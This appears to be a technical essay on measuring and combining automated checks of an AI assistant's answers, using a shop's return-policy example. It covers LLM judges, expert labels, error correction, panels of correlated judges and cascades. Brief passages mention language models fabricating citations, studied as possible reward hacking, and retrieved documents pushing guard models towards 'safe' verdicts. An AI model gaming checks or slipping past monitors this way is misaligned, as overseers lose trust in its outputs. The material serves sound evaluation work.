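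When the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high as in cases with no uncertainty, which would raise a disagreement rate of 20% to 39%. Real medical uncertainty had almost no effect. Giving reviewers all the relevant information, such as the date of the customer's order, may therefore help, but it wouldn't eliminate disagreement, because missing information explained only about 3% of the variation.

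Experts' mistakes also distort the measured share of bad answers, especially when bad answers are rare. Suppose 2% of the shop's 10,000 answers are bad, and a member of staff catches 95% of the bad answers and wrongly rejects 1% of the good ones. That person would reject 190 bad answers and 98 good ones, so the measured share would be 2.9% instead of 2%. A second person could read only those 288 answers and correct most of the 98 mistakes, but wouldn't find the ten bad answers that the first person passed.

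### Rubrics and adjudication

Teams usually respond to disagreement by writing a more precise rubric and settling conflicting labels under an agreed procedure (adjudication). *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) argues for a more precise rubric. People and models labelled items from astronomy with categories such as "answered" and "not addressed". Kappa was only about 0.2 between people, but 0.60 between two leading models from different companies. A team that validated its judge against another model would have got a kappa about three times as high as the one between people. The paper recommends using fewer categories and criteria that a reader can check, and scoring judges only after people reach a set level of agreement with each other.

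For the shop, checking whether an answer gives the period on the policy page is easier than checking whether it is helpful. But more specific criteria may reduce disagreement only slightly. In the HealthBench data, criteria that called for more value judgments produced more disagreement, but the wording of the criterion, its length and the length of the answer together explained only about 1% of the disagreement.

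*CheckerBench* (2026) had three people independently label 600 items that a model judge had already graded, without showing them the judge's verdicts or which model had produced the work. Hiding the verdicts matters because reviewers who see them may go along with them. A majority vote settled the 57 items on which the reviewers disagreed. The judge matched the reviewers' final labels on 556 of the 600 items, or 92.7%.

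A vote among three reviewers always settles a pass-or-fail label, but it doesn't show why they disagreed. The shop's manager could read both sides' reasons, make a ruling and add it to the rubric for later reviewers to follow. Keeping the original labels is also useful, because the number of splits helps show how much to trust the final labels.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) points out that a criterion can have several valid interpretations, so a rater may consider more than one rating correct. Suppose an assistant gives the right return period but doesn't mention that the shoes must be unworn. One reviewer could reasonably pass that answer and another fail it. If only one verdict is recorded as correct, a judge that chose the other reasonable verdict would be counted as wrong. The manager can clarify the rule or leave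 such answers out when measuring the judge's errors.

Pooling several people's labels can also make a judge look better than it is. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) reports that judges often appear to match or surpass people on pooled labels when the people disagree among themselves. Averaging is one likely reason. Suppose three people and a judge are each right about 80% of answers, and their mistakes are independent. The majority of the three people is right about 90% of the time, so the judge agrees with the majority on 74% of answers, while any two of the people agree on only 68%. The judge looks better than the people although it is equally accurate. A fair test would also compare each person with the majority of the other people.

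### Judges compared with clinicians

Medicine has an unusually large number of studies that compare judges with experts. Li and colleagues summarised the results of those that reported one of three common measures:

| Measure | Studies | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of verdicts that match | 13 | 0.66–0.96 | 0.83 |
| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.78 |
| Correlation of scores | 13 | 0.40–0.94 | 0.69 |

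These figures are respectable, but they come from a minority of the 134 studies in the review and depend on how each study defined a match. One judge agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items, but with the majority of experts on only 51%. Another study reported 80% agreement but a kappa of only 0.59. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 when it checked medical concepts and 0.24 when researchers had altered the concepts, so a good result on ordinary material may not carry over to material with errors.

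Studies often use few experts. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found a median of three across 49 studies. Thirteen studies used none, and only five used 20 or more. Most of the evidence also comes from archived cases. Li and colleagues suggest running a judge on current cases without showing clinicians its verdicts, which would reveal its errors under working conditions before it could influence anyone's care.

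*Vintage Code, Modern Judges* (Fandina, Amram and colleagues, 2025) describes a shortage of experts who can evaluate programs in old languages such as COBOL. Without these experts, a company may end up using one unverified model to approve another's output.

When experts are scarce, different people usually label different items, and few items have several labels. That makes it hard to tell whether a model judge is as reliable as a person. *AltRA-Test* (2026) proposes a test for this situation, which checks whether agreement within a panel that includes the judge is lower than agreement within an all-human panel by more than a chosen margin. About 100 labelled items are often enough. The result depended more on the dataset than on the judge or its prompt, so passing on one task is weak evidence that a judge would pass on another.

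The test can't detect mistakes that the judge and the people share. If the shop's staff haven't heard that the policy page is out of date, both they and the judge will pass answer (E), and their agreement will look perfect.

### Which answers to label

Experts who review only the flagged answers, where most of the problems seem to be, can measure the judge's precision but not how many bad answers it missed. If they read all 640 of the shop's flagged answers, they would find that 150 are bad, but they would miss the 50 bad answers among the 9,360 that the judge passed.

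*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) shows that reviewing a sample of passed items can uncover errors. Its author used an automatic verifier to check citations that language models had written, and a judge to re-examine some of the verifier's verdicts. The judge never saw the citations that the verifier had called real. The author checked 20 of those by hand and found that only 12 were real. Reviewing only the flagged citations would have missed this problem. Because the sample is so small, the verifier's true accuracy on these citations could be anywhere from 39% to 78%, and one person supplied all the labels.

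A random sample of all traffic is the simplest way to estimate the overall share of bad answers. With 400 labels and a true share of 2%, the standard error, which is the typical size of the random error, is about 0.7 percentage points. The shop can do better by sampling flagged and passed answers separately and weighting the results:

share bad = share flagged × share bad among flagged + share passed × share bad among passed.

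Suppose staff label 100 flagged answers and find 23 bad ones, then label 300 passed answers and find two. If each group's rate of bad answers is weighted by the group's share of all answers, the overall estimate is 0.064 × 0.23 + 0.936 × 0.0067, or 2.1%. The standard error is about 0.5 percentage points, and a simple random sample would need more than 800 labels to match it. Without the weights, the estimate would be 25 out of 400, or 6.3%, which is about three times the weighted estimate.

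*Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) used the same idea to choose between two judges. Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek graded the same 3,000 answers and disagreed on 252. One of the authors labelled all 252 disagreements and a sample of 252 from the 2,748 answers on which the judges agreed, so each sampled answer stood for about 11. After weighting, DeepSeek matched the human labels on 91.4% of answers and Claude on 90.0%. These figures imply that labelling only the disagreements would have missed roughly 150 of DeepSeek's 260 or so errors, because Claude had given the same grades on those answers.

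### Correcting the share of flagged answers

A team may already know its judge's error rates from a labelled set. It can then estimate the share of bad answers in new traffic without labelling any of it. The starting point is the earlier formula for the share of answers that the judge flags, here called *p*:

*p* = *b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*,

where *b* is the share that are bad, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false alarm rate, as before. Collecting the terms with *b* gives *p* = *f* + *b*(1 − *m* − *f*), and therefore

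*b* = (*p* − *f*) / (1 − *m* − *f*).

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. The regression that Jain and colleagues fitted to 14 judges uses the same relationship. For the shop, *p* is 6.4%, *m* is 25% and *f* is 5%, so *b* is 0.014/0.70, or 2.0%. The formula recovers the true share exactly because the example's error rates are exact.

In practice the shop only has estimates of *f* and *m*, and the result is very sensitive to the false alarm rate, *f*. If *f* is really 4% instead of 5%, the same 6.4% flag rate implies that 0.024/0.71, or 3.4%, of answers are bad, up from 2.0%. The miss rate, *m*, matters much less. If it were 35% instead of 25%, the estimate would rise only from 2.0% to 2.3%.

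Suppose the shop measured *f* on 100 answers that its staff had labelled good, and the judge flagged five of them. The standard error is

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 100) = 0.022,

or about two points. With *f* two points lower, at 3%, the corrected share would be 4.7%. With *f* two points higher, at 7%, it would be −0.9%, which is impossible. The 95% confidence interval for *f* is wider still, at roughly 2% to 11%. An estimate that could mean anything from no bad answers to nearly 6% is almost worthless to the shop.

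More labels would improve the estimate only slowly. To estimate the share of bad answers to within half a percentage point, with 95% confidence, the shop would need to measure *f* on about 14,000 good answers. It could get the same precision without a judge by labelling about 3,000 randomly chosen answers. So when bad answers are rare and the judge flags many good ones, correcting its scores with a fresh set of labels takes more labelling than estimating the share directly from a random sample.

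The correction is better suited to tracking changes over time. The shop can measure *m* and *f* once and reuse them every week, and an error in *f* largely cancels out when the shop compares two weeks. If the share of flags rises from 6.4% to 7.8%, the share of bad answers has risen by 0.014/(1 − *m* − *f*), which is 2.0 percentage points whether *f* is 4% or 5%. This works only if the judge's error rates stay the same, and Li's results for coding agents showed that they can change when the graded model does.

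### Fitting the error rates and the bad share together

The formula treats *m* and *f* as known and ignores what the new traffic might reveal about them. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate all three numbers at once. Their method starts from the probability of everything that the team can observe:

| Observation | Probability |
|---|---|
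| Expert says bad, judge flags | *b*(1 − *m*) |
| Expert says bad, judge passes | *bm* |
| Expert says good, judge flags | (1 − *b*)*f* |
| Expert says good, judge passes | (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*) |
| No expert label, judge flags | *b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f* |
| No expert label, judge passes | *bm* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*) |

Maximum likelihood estimation finds the values of *b*, *m* and *f* that make the actual counts most probable. With few labels, it can produce implausible error rates. Shen and colleagues therefore restrict *m* and *f* to 75% credible intervals based on the labelled answers. These intervals narrow as more answers are labelled. If a judge flagged five of 100 good answers, *f* would be restricted to between roughly 3% and 8%.

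The restriction makes the estimate more stable, but it introduces some bias if the true value lies outside the range. In the researchers' tests, the added stability usually outweighed the bias when labels were scarce. The method's mean squared error, the average of the squared errors, was up to about 9% lower than that of comparable methods. A version that grouped answers by the judge's confidence had an error up to about 30% lower than the best alternative by the same measure. These best results correspond to reductions of about 5% and 16% in the typical error. For the shop, a 16% reduction would bring an uncertainty of three points down to about 2.5.

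### Prediction-powered inference

Another method doesn't need the error rates at all. Prediction-powered inference measures how far the judge's overall score is off on a random sample of labelled answers, then subtracts that amount from its score on the rest:

estimate = share flagged in the unlabelled answers + (share bad − share flagged) in the labelled sample.

Suppose staff label a random sample of 400 of the 10,000 answers and find ten bad ones, or 2.5%. The judge flags 28 of the same 400, or 7.0%, so it overstates the share of bad answers by 4.5 percentage points. It flags 6.4% of the other 9,600 answers, and subtracting the 4.5 points gives an estimate of 1.9%.

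If the labelled answers are a random sample, this estimate is correct on average, whatever mistakes the judge makes. But it can be imprecise, because the shop's judge gives so many wrong verdicts that the measured overstatement would vary a lot from one sample to the next. The estimate's standard error is about 1.2 points, compared with 0.7 for an estimate from the staff's labels alone.

A weighted version solves this by averaging the prediction-powered estimate with the estimate from expert labels alone. The prediction-powered estimate gets more weight when the judge's verdicts track the experts' more closely. For the shop, its best weight is about 0.22, which gives 0.22 × 1.9 + 0.78 × 2.5, or 2.4%. With the best weight, the method is never less precise than using the labels alone.

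*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives practical steps for correcting a judge's scores with a sample of human labels. The team should choose the sample at random and tune the judge's prompt on other answers, because a judge tuned on the sample would look more accurate there than elsewhere. To compare two versions of an assistant on the same questions, the team should label both versions' answers to each sampled question. It should also check the squared correlation, ρ², between the judge's scores and the human ones. If ρ² is below 0.2, the paper recommends either improving the judge and testing it on new data, or discarding its scores and analysing only the human labels.

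By that rule, the shop would have to discard its judge's scores. The judge gives the right verdict on 94.6% of answers, but the squared correlation between its flags and the correct labels is only 0.16.

### A limit on label savings

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how many labels any such method can save. They looked at pass/fail verdicts, with random labels and an unlimited supply of judge verdicts. The best possible method makes each label worth at most

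1 / (1 − ρ²)

ordinary labels. With the shop's ρ² of 0.16, that is 1.19, so 400 labels could do the work of about 476. Reducing the judge's false alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise ρ² to 0.44 and make the same 400 labels worth about 720.

Their main result applies when the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the model it grades. In that case, ρ² can't exceed 0.5, and no unbiased method can more than double the value of the labels. The shop meets this condition, since its assistant is right 98% of the time and its judge 94.6%. The judge makes 540 mistakes on a set with only 200 bad answers, which helps explain why its verdicts can't replace many of the staff's.

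Dorner and colleagues prove that, at any level of agreement from 50% to just under 100%, a judge can have a ρ² of zero and save no labels. A judge that passes almost everything has a ρ² close to zero and saves very few.

The researchers also calculated the limit for real models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, labels were worth less than twice as much with a judge as without one, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, the gain came close to double for some models but never reached it. Using the judge's confidence instead of a pass/fail verdict helped a little. These models are old, but the formula doesn't depend on the models used.

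The limit is looser when grading is much easier than answering, or when a strong judge grades a weak model. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the graded model, labels can be up to four times as informative. The main result may well not apply to teams that grade a small model with a larger one. However, the condition is about accuracy on the actual task, and a large judge without the policy page could still be wrong more often than a small assistant that has it.

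The result also assumes that the team labels answers at random. The shop used the same judge but sampled 100 flagged and 300 passed answers separately, which made each label about as informative as 2.1 ordinary ones. When an assistant gives few bad answers, choosing which answers to label can therefore reduce the number of labels needed more than a better formula can.

### Choosing labels to measure the judge

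Sometimes the team wants to know how reliable the judge is, not how many answers are bad. In *Metric Match*, Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026) use other models to help choose which answers experts should label for this purpose. For example, a judge may have scored 2,000 answers from 1 to 5, while the team can have experts score only 50.

1. Several other models score all 2,000 answers, and a program calculates how strongly their scores correlate with the judge's. Say the average correlation is 0.70.
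2. The program draws 20 random sets of 50 answers and calculates the same correlation within each set. One set might give 0.58, another 0.69 and another 0.81.
3. Experts score the set whose correlation is closest to the overall figure, here the one with 0.69.
4. The correlation between the judge and the experts on that set is the estimate of the judge's reliability.

The method assumes that a set of answers typical of how the models agree with each other is also typical of how the judge agrees with people. This assumption held fairly well in the researchers' tests. Across 15 datasets and four measures of agreement, the average error was 18.7% lower than with randomly chosen answers, and the method needed 32.5% fewer labels for the same accuracy. In a medical example, where experts' time is expensive, it saved $1,041.67. It did less well at deciding whether a judge was above a set standard,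 beating random selection about 65% of the time.

The shop couldn't reuse those 50 answers to estimate its share of bad answers by prediction-powered inference, because that method needs a random sample. A high correlation also wouldn't show that the judge is good enough, because a judge can rank answers in the same order as the experts and still pass too many bad ones.

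## How the layers combine

With the policy page, the shop's judge should catch three of the four bad answers by itself. The table lists the reason for each catch and miss, assuming every layer works as intended.

| Answer | Relevance check | Harm detector | Judge with the policy page | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A) "30 days" | passes: on the subject | passes: harmless | passes: matches the page | passes: correct |
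| (B) "60 days" | misses: changing the number barely moves the embedding | misses: no category for wrong facts | catches: contradicts the page | catches: knows the period |
| (C) shoe styles | catches: far from the question | misses: harmless | catches: doesn't answer the question | catches: doesn't answer the question |
| (D) "30 days" and an insult | misses: still about the return period | catches, if a mild insult exceeds the threshold | catches, if the rubric covers tone | catches: rude |
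| (E) "30 days", out of date | misses: same words as (A) | misses: harmless | misses: matches the outdated page | catches, if the expert knows of the change |

In the table, a judge that has the policy page catches everything the relevance check and the harm detector catch, so in principle they add nothing to it. They help only when the judge makes a mistake that they don't, or when an answer needs checking faster than the judge can evaluate it.

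The expert's column applies only to answers an expert reads. An expert who reads only flagged answers will never see (E), because all three automated layers pass it. But an outdated page affects every customer who asks about returns, so a random sample should reveal the error fairly easily. If 100 of the 10,000 answers repeat the old return period, a random sample of 300 will include at least one about 95% of the time.

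Research on hallucinations also favours combining different kinds of check. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) reports that no family of detectors was best on every benchmark. Disagreement between repeated answers can reveal unstable reasoning. But a model that has learned a falsehood may repeat it consistently, and then the most direct test is to compare the answer with outside evidence.

A different kind of check isn't always useful, though. Marín also tested his 212 human-written errors with a classifier that judges whether one text implies another. It picked out the wrong answer in only 57.5% of the pairs, fewer than plain cosine similarity did.

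### Flag if any layer flags, or only if all do

Under the "any" rule, the system flags an answer if at least one layer flags it. Under the "all" rule, it flags an answer only if every layer does. Take two layers with miss rates *m*₁ and *m*₂ and false alarm rates *f*₁ and *f*₂. If their errors are independent, the combined rates are:

| Rule | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any | *m*₁*m*₂ | 1 − (1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂) |
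| All | 1 − (1 − *m*₁)(1 − *m*₂) | *f*₁*f*₂ |

Suppose layer one misses 60% of bad answers and wrongly flags 2% of good ones. Layer two is the shop's judge, which misses 25% and wrongly flags 5%. On 10,000 answers, 200 of them bad:

| Arrangement | Bad answers missed | Good answers flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer one alone | 120 | 196 | 29% |
| Layer two alone | 50 | 490 | 23% |
| Any, independent errors | 30 | 676 | 20% |
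| All, independent errors | 140 | 10 | 86% |
| Any, layer two's misses all among layer one's | 50 | 676 | 18% |

A layer improves detection only if it catches bad answers that the other layers miss. With independent errors, layer one catches 20 of the 50 bad answers that the judge misses, but adds 186 false alarms. In the last row, layer one also misses all 50. The judge already catches the 80 bad answers that layer one does catch, so the shop gets the 186 extra false alarms and no new catches.

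Most real pairs will fall somewhere between these cases. If φ is the correlation between the two layers' misses on bad answers, then

share missed by both = *m*₁*m*₂ + φ√[*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂)].

A φ of 0 gives 30 missed answers, 0.2 gives about 38, and 0.47, the highest value possible with these miss rates, gives 50.

The right rule depends on which error is worse. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) studies committees that accept a model's database query only if every judge approves it, so a single flag rejects the query, as under the "any" rule. The "all" rule suits a live filter that must rarely block a good answer. Jain and colleagues' four-vote veto lies between the two.

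### How independent the layers are

Each of the automated layers can contain a language model, so they may not be independent checks. Ragas uses one to write the questions it compares, and Microsoft's harm evaluators use GPT-4o. If the shop used a single model to write those questions, detect harm and judge accuracy, a bad answer in a language the model handles poorly could get past all three layers.

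A check may fail in the same cases as the system it monitors, even when the two use models from different suppliers. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) warns that models from different sources can share training data, design choices and evaluation methods.

Material in the prompt can also mislead several layers at once. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025), harmless Wikipedia documents in the prompt pushed guard models' verdicts towards "safe". But the guards differed in which queries they handled well. OpenAI's gpt-oss models made the fewest errors on unsafe queries but raised the most false alarms on safe ones. Llama Guard 4 was the least robust on unsafe queries and the most stable on safe ones.

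A check that doesn't use a language model is more likely to make errors that are independent of a model judge's. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) found that a set of fixed rules and a model judge missed harmful actions by AI agents almost independently, whereas pairs of judges missed many of the same ones. The shop could write a rule that flags any answer about returns that contains a number of days other than 30. The rule would catch "You have 60 days" even if the judge passed it, but it would miss "You have two months" and wrongly flag "We'll refund you within 5 days."

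### Panels of judges

A panel combines several judges' verdicts on the same answer, usually by majority vote. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) made an early case for panels. Across six datasets, a panel of smaller models from different families outperformed a single large judge, showed less bias towards answers from models in its own families, and cost less than a seventh as much.

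The case for voting depends on judges making different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this using 71 models' answers to about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong options at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

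Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers controlled for company. Goel and colleagues found the same pattern with accuracy. Picking the strongest model from each company is therefore a poor way to get independent judges.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much information a panel's votes contain. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. For each pair, the correct label was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. Kohli calculated the correlation between every two judges' errors and converted the average, φ̄, into a number of effective votes:

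effective votes = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)φ̄],

where *k* is the number of judges. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.2 independent votes. Five judges with the same correlation would already be worth nearly two, and no number of them would reach 2.6.

The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. The best single judge scored 71.8%, and on two other datasets the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Identifying the best judge requires human labels, so a panel may still be a reasonable choice for a team without them.

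Even when all nine judges agreed, as they did on 319 pairs, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, which could make this test unusually hard. But the nine judges were again worth only two independent votes on RewardBench, where each pair has a fixed correct choice.

Mixing judges from different model families helped little, because the average correlation between judges was about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families. The most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different families and had a correlation of 0.60. Prompting the judges to reason first raised the average correlation to 0.46.

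If the misses of the shop's two layers had a correlation of 0.39, the layers together would miss about 47 bad answers. Layer one would then catch only about three of the judge's 50 misses instead of 20.

In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) extended the panel to 32 models on the same three datasets and still found only 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes. Choosing judges for their differences worked better than adding more judges. In panels of five and seven, replacing at most two judges raised a measure of diversity by 25–56% and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. The judges they removed were among the six most accurate, and the replacements ranked 15th to 32nd. A weaker judge can evidently be more useful to a panel than another strong one that makes the same mistakes, although the gains in accuracy were small.

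### Discounting judges that err together

Suppose the shop adds a second judge with the same error rates as the first, and both flag an answer. Each judge flags 75% of bad answers and 5% of good ones, so a flag is 15 times as likely on a bad answer. Before any verdict, the odds that an answer is bad are 200 to 9,800, or 0.0204. If the judges err independently, two flags raise the odds to 0.0204 × 15 × 15 = 4.6, a probability of 82%. If the second judge always repeats the first, the probability stays at 23%, the same as after one flag, and a method that assumes independence would greatly overstate it at 82%.

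Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, estimate how much each flag should count. An Ising model, originally from physics, describes a set of yes/no variables that influence one another in pairs. Here, each variable is a judge's verdict, *J*ⱼ, which is 1 for a flag and 0 for a pass. The resulting decision rule is

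log-odds that the answer is bad = *b*₀ + Σ *a*ⱼ*J*ⱼ + Σ *b*ⱼₖ*J*ⱼ*J*ₖ.

The constant *b*₀ reflects the base rate and the evidence from every judge passing the answer. The weight *a*ⱼ is how much a flag from judge *j* counts when no other judge flags. The last term adjusts for each pair of judges that both flag. If two judges' tendency to flag together is stronger on good answers than on bad ones, *b*ⱼₖ is negative, and their two flags together count for less than the sum of their separate weights.

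A simpler version assumes that the judges influence one another equally on good and bad answers. The pair terms then cancel, leaving a weighted vote whose weights already account for the correlation between judges.

Agreement between judges can also carry information that a vote count discards. In an example on Balasubramanian's conference poster, two of three judges tend to agree on one class of item and disagree on the other. Whether those two agree therefore helps identify the class, even if each judge's verdict is of little use alone.

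The method needs no human labels for fitting. It starts with a rough probability that each answer is bad, uses these probabilities to estimate the judges' reliability and their pairwise links, and then recalculates the probabilities. It repeats these steps until the estimates settle. Amazon Science's *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* reports the accuracy of ten-judge panels on three tasks:

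| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote | Allowing for dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of a passage | 80.4% | 82.0% | 91.2% |
| Toxicity | 69.5% | 69.4% | 79.2% |
| Correctness of a summary | 56.1% | 73.7% | 80.6% |

These gains of 7 to 10 points over the weighted vote are much larger than any that Kohli achieved by changing the voting method. Kohli's most reliable methods, which assumed that the judges were independent once the correct label was known, closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. The Ising model drops that assumption, and the two studies also used different tasks. The gains are measured only against other voting rules, so they don't show that the panel beats its best member.

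The results may not carry over to the shop. About half of the toxicity and summary items were positive cases, but only 2% of the shop's answers are bad. Ten judges form 45 pairs, and 3,000 of the shop's answers would include only about 60 bad ones to show how those pairs behave. The method also cannot detect a mistake that every judge makes, such as all ten passing (E), because nothing in their verdicts would reveal it.

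In a related approach, *From Many Voices to One* tries to separate an answer's true quality from features that sway several judges at once, such as length. A team that only wants to know whether its panel is redundant can look for clusters of judges that agree unusually often, as Amazon Science suggests. This is easy to do with existing logs, but people still have to label some answers to find out whether a cluster agrees because its judges are right.

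### Cascades

A cascade first runs a layer that needs few resources, then sends only some answers to one that needs more. If the shop's judge reads only the answers that layer one passes, the final verdicts match those of the "any" rule, but the judge still reads 9,724 of the 10,000 answers. If the judge reads only the 276 answers that layer one flags, the verdicts match those of the "all" rule. This cuts the judge's work by 97% but misses 140 bad answers.

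In a more selective cascade, the first layer decides the cases where its confidence is high and sends the uncertain ones to the next layer. It should make only the type of decision, flagging or approving, that it makes reliably. The relevance check, for example, could flag answers with very low scores but shouldn't approve any without further checks.

Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, built cascades from decision models, which return a probability for each preset verdict and write no text. The most accurate model judged every item first and passed the items it was least confident about to a second model, which could pass some on to a third. On three of five kinds of hallucination, this raised balanced accuracy by 1.9 to 3.3 points over the best single decision model. The cascade also matched or beat gpt-6-sol, a general model, at 1–3%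 of the cost. The researchers chose how many items to pass on using the same items they tested on, so these gains are somewhat optimistic.

The decision models' confidence separated right verdicts from wrong ones only moderately well, so it is an imperfect guide to which answers need a second look. A judge given the outdated policy page would be confident about (E), so a cascade would never send that answer to an expert.

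### A guarantee for the confident verdicts

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) presents a cascade of judges that limits how often its verdicts disagree with people. The cascade compares two answers and predicts which most people would prefer. If no judge is confident enough, it gives no verdict.

To estimate confidence, the researchers simulate several annotators. They prompt the judge up to five times, each time with a few examples of a different person's preferences. They then average the probabilities the judge gives each choice. If the five probabilities for the first answer are 0.90, 0.80, 0.95, 0.30 and 0.60, the confidence is 0.71.

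On one dataset, this reduced GPT-4's expected calibration error from 0.217 to 0.095. Examples with random labels reduced it to 0.113, so most of the improvement seems to come from averaging several prompts, and only a little from people's actual preferences.

The next step sets the confidence threshold with a few hundred human labels, 500 in the main experiments:

1. The team chooses a limit on disagreement, such as 10%, and an acceptable chance of exceeding it, also 10% in the paper.
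2. Starting from a very high threshold, a program counts how many of the labelled verdicts above it disagree with people.
3. It calculates an upper confidence bound on the true disagreement rate. If 12 of 200 verdicts disagree, the observed rate is 6% and the bound is about 9%, so the threshold is acceptable.
4. It lowers the threshold and repeats the calculation. If 21 of 260 verdicts now disagree, the observed rate is 8%, but the bound is about 11%. The program stops and keeps the previous threshold.

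In a cascade, the program sets each judge's threshold using the labelled cases that earlier judges left undecided, and divides the acceptable chance of failure among the judges.

For at least 90% of the labelled sets a team might draw, the verdicts the cascade gives are guaranteed to disagree with people no more often than the chosen limit. This guarantee assumes that the labelled cases are a random sample from the same source as the new ones. When the researchers took the labelled and test cases from different groups of graded models, the cascade still met its target in over 90% of trials. This is encouraging, but it tests only one way in which new cases can differ from the labelled ones.

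On conversations from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 agreed with people 78% of the time when it judged every pair. With a target of 85% agreement, the cascade met the target in 91% of 1,000 trials and gave a verdict on 63% of the pairs. GPT-4 gave 17.5% of those verdicts, and two cheaper models gave the rest. Choosing the threshold from the observed disagreement rate, without the upper bound, met the target in fewer than 60% of trials.

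The cascade's cost depends on how many annotators the team simulates. With five, it cost 2.8 times as much as prompting GPT-4 once for every pair. With one, it cost 0.66 times as much and covered almost as many pairs, so most teams would have little reason to simulate five.

The guarantee covers agreement but not the miss rate, which is the more serious limitation for the shop. A judge that passed every answer would meet a 95% agreement target while missing all 200 bad ones. The shop would need a separate limit on misses, with a threshold set using answers already known to be bad.

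*SCOPE* (2026) also limits the error rate among accepted verdicts in pairwise comparisons. It estimates uncertainty by combining the judge's preferences under both orders of the answers. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) extends this kind of guarantee from preferences to factual correctness. When the judge is too uncertain, the system first searches for evidence. The search could help if the policy page were missing from the prompt, but limiting errors among accepted verdicts still doesn't limit the miss rate.

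### What the layers cost

If the model judge costs $0.001 per answer and an expert's reading costs $2, judging all 10,000 answers costs $10, and having experts check the 640 that the judge flags costs $1,280. Having experts read everything would cost $20,000.

The price of a judge therefore matters much less than how many answers it sends to people. In Liu and colleagues' test of answers against source documents, gpt-6-sol and a small decision model called pplx had the same balanced accuracy, 82.7%, but nearly opposite errors. The table applies their prices and error rates to the shop's 10,000 answers:

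| Judge | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Bad answers missed | Judging cost | Cost of reading the flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pplx | 31.5% | 3.2% | 63 | $0.34 | about $900 |
| gpt-6-sol | 5.9% | 28.8% | 12 | $41 | about $6,000 |

Switching from pplx to gpt-6-sol catches 51 more bad answers at about $100 each, almost all for experts' time. The rates come from another dataset and would probably differ at the shop, but the calculation would work the same way.

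The shop can use the same prices to decide whether a second layer is worthwhile. If the two layers' errors are independent, adding layer one under the "any" rule sends 206 more answers to the experts, which costs $412. Of those answers, 20 are bad, so each extra catch costs about $21. If the judge already catches every bad answer that layer one catches, the shop pays $372 for experts to read 186 more good answers and catches no more bad ones.

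Alternatively, a second judge could grade only the 640 flagged answers, for 64 cents. If it had the same error rates as the first judge and their errors were independent, it would confirm 137 flags and reduce the experts' bill to about $274. But it would also drop about 38 of the 150 bad answers, so the shop would save roughly $27 for each bad answer it let through. That tradeoff might be acceptable for a slightly unhelpful reply about shoes, but not for dangerous advice. The saving would be smaller if the second judge tended to repeat the first one's false alarms.

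Uncertain answers can cost even more to review than flagged ones. Jung and colleagues' cascade left 37% of Chatbot Arena pairs undecided at the 85% target. If the same share of the shop's answers were undecided, experts would have to read 3,700 answers, for $7,400. The shop could have them read only a sample, but then it wouldn't have a verdict on every answer.

### Whether more layers create false assurance

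A team with several layers may trust the combined result too much. Three layers that each miss 25% of bad answers would together miss 1.6% if their errors were independent, or about three of the shop's 200 bad answers. If all three layers missed the same answers, they would miss 50. A manager who multiplied the separate rates would expect about three misses and might therefore cut back on expert review.

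An extra layer can't reduce the number of catches under the "any" rule, which is the usual argument for adding even a partly redundant one. But this argument applies only to detection. It leaves out the false alarms, which take up experts' time, and it doesn't help a manager who has overestimated the system. It is better to measure the combined miss rate directly and never calculate it from the separate rates.

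Reading a random sample of passed answers isn't enough to tell how many bad answers the two layers together miss. A sample of 400 passed answers will contain about one bad answer if the layers miss 30 and about two if they miss 50, so the shop couldn't tell these cases apart.

Running both layers on answers already known to be bad is more efficient. Of 80 such answers, the judge should miss about 20. If the two layers' errors are independent, layer one should catch about eight of those 20. If it catches only one or none, it is probably redundant.

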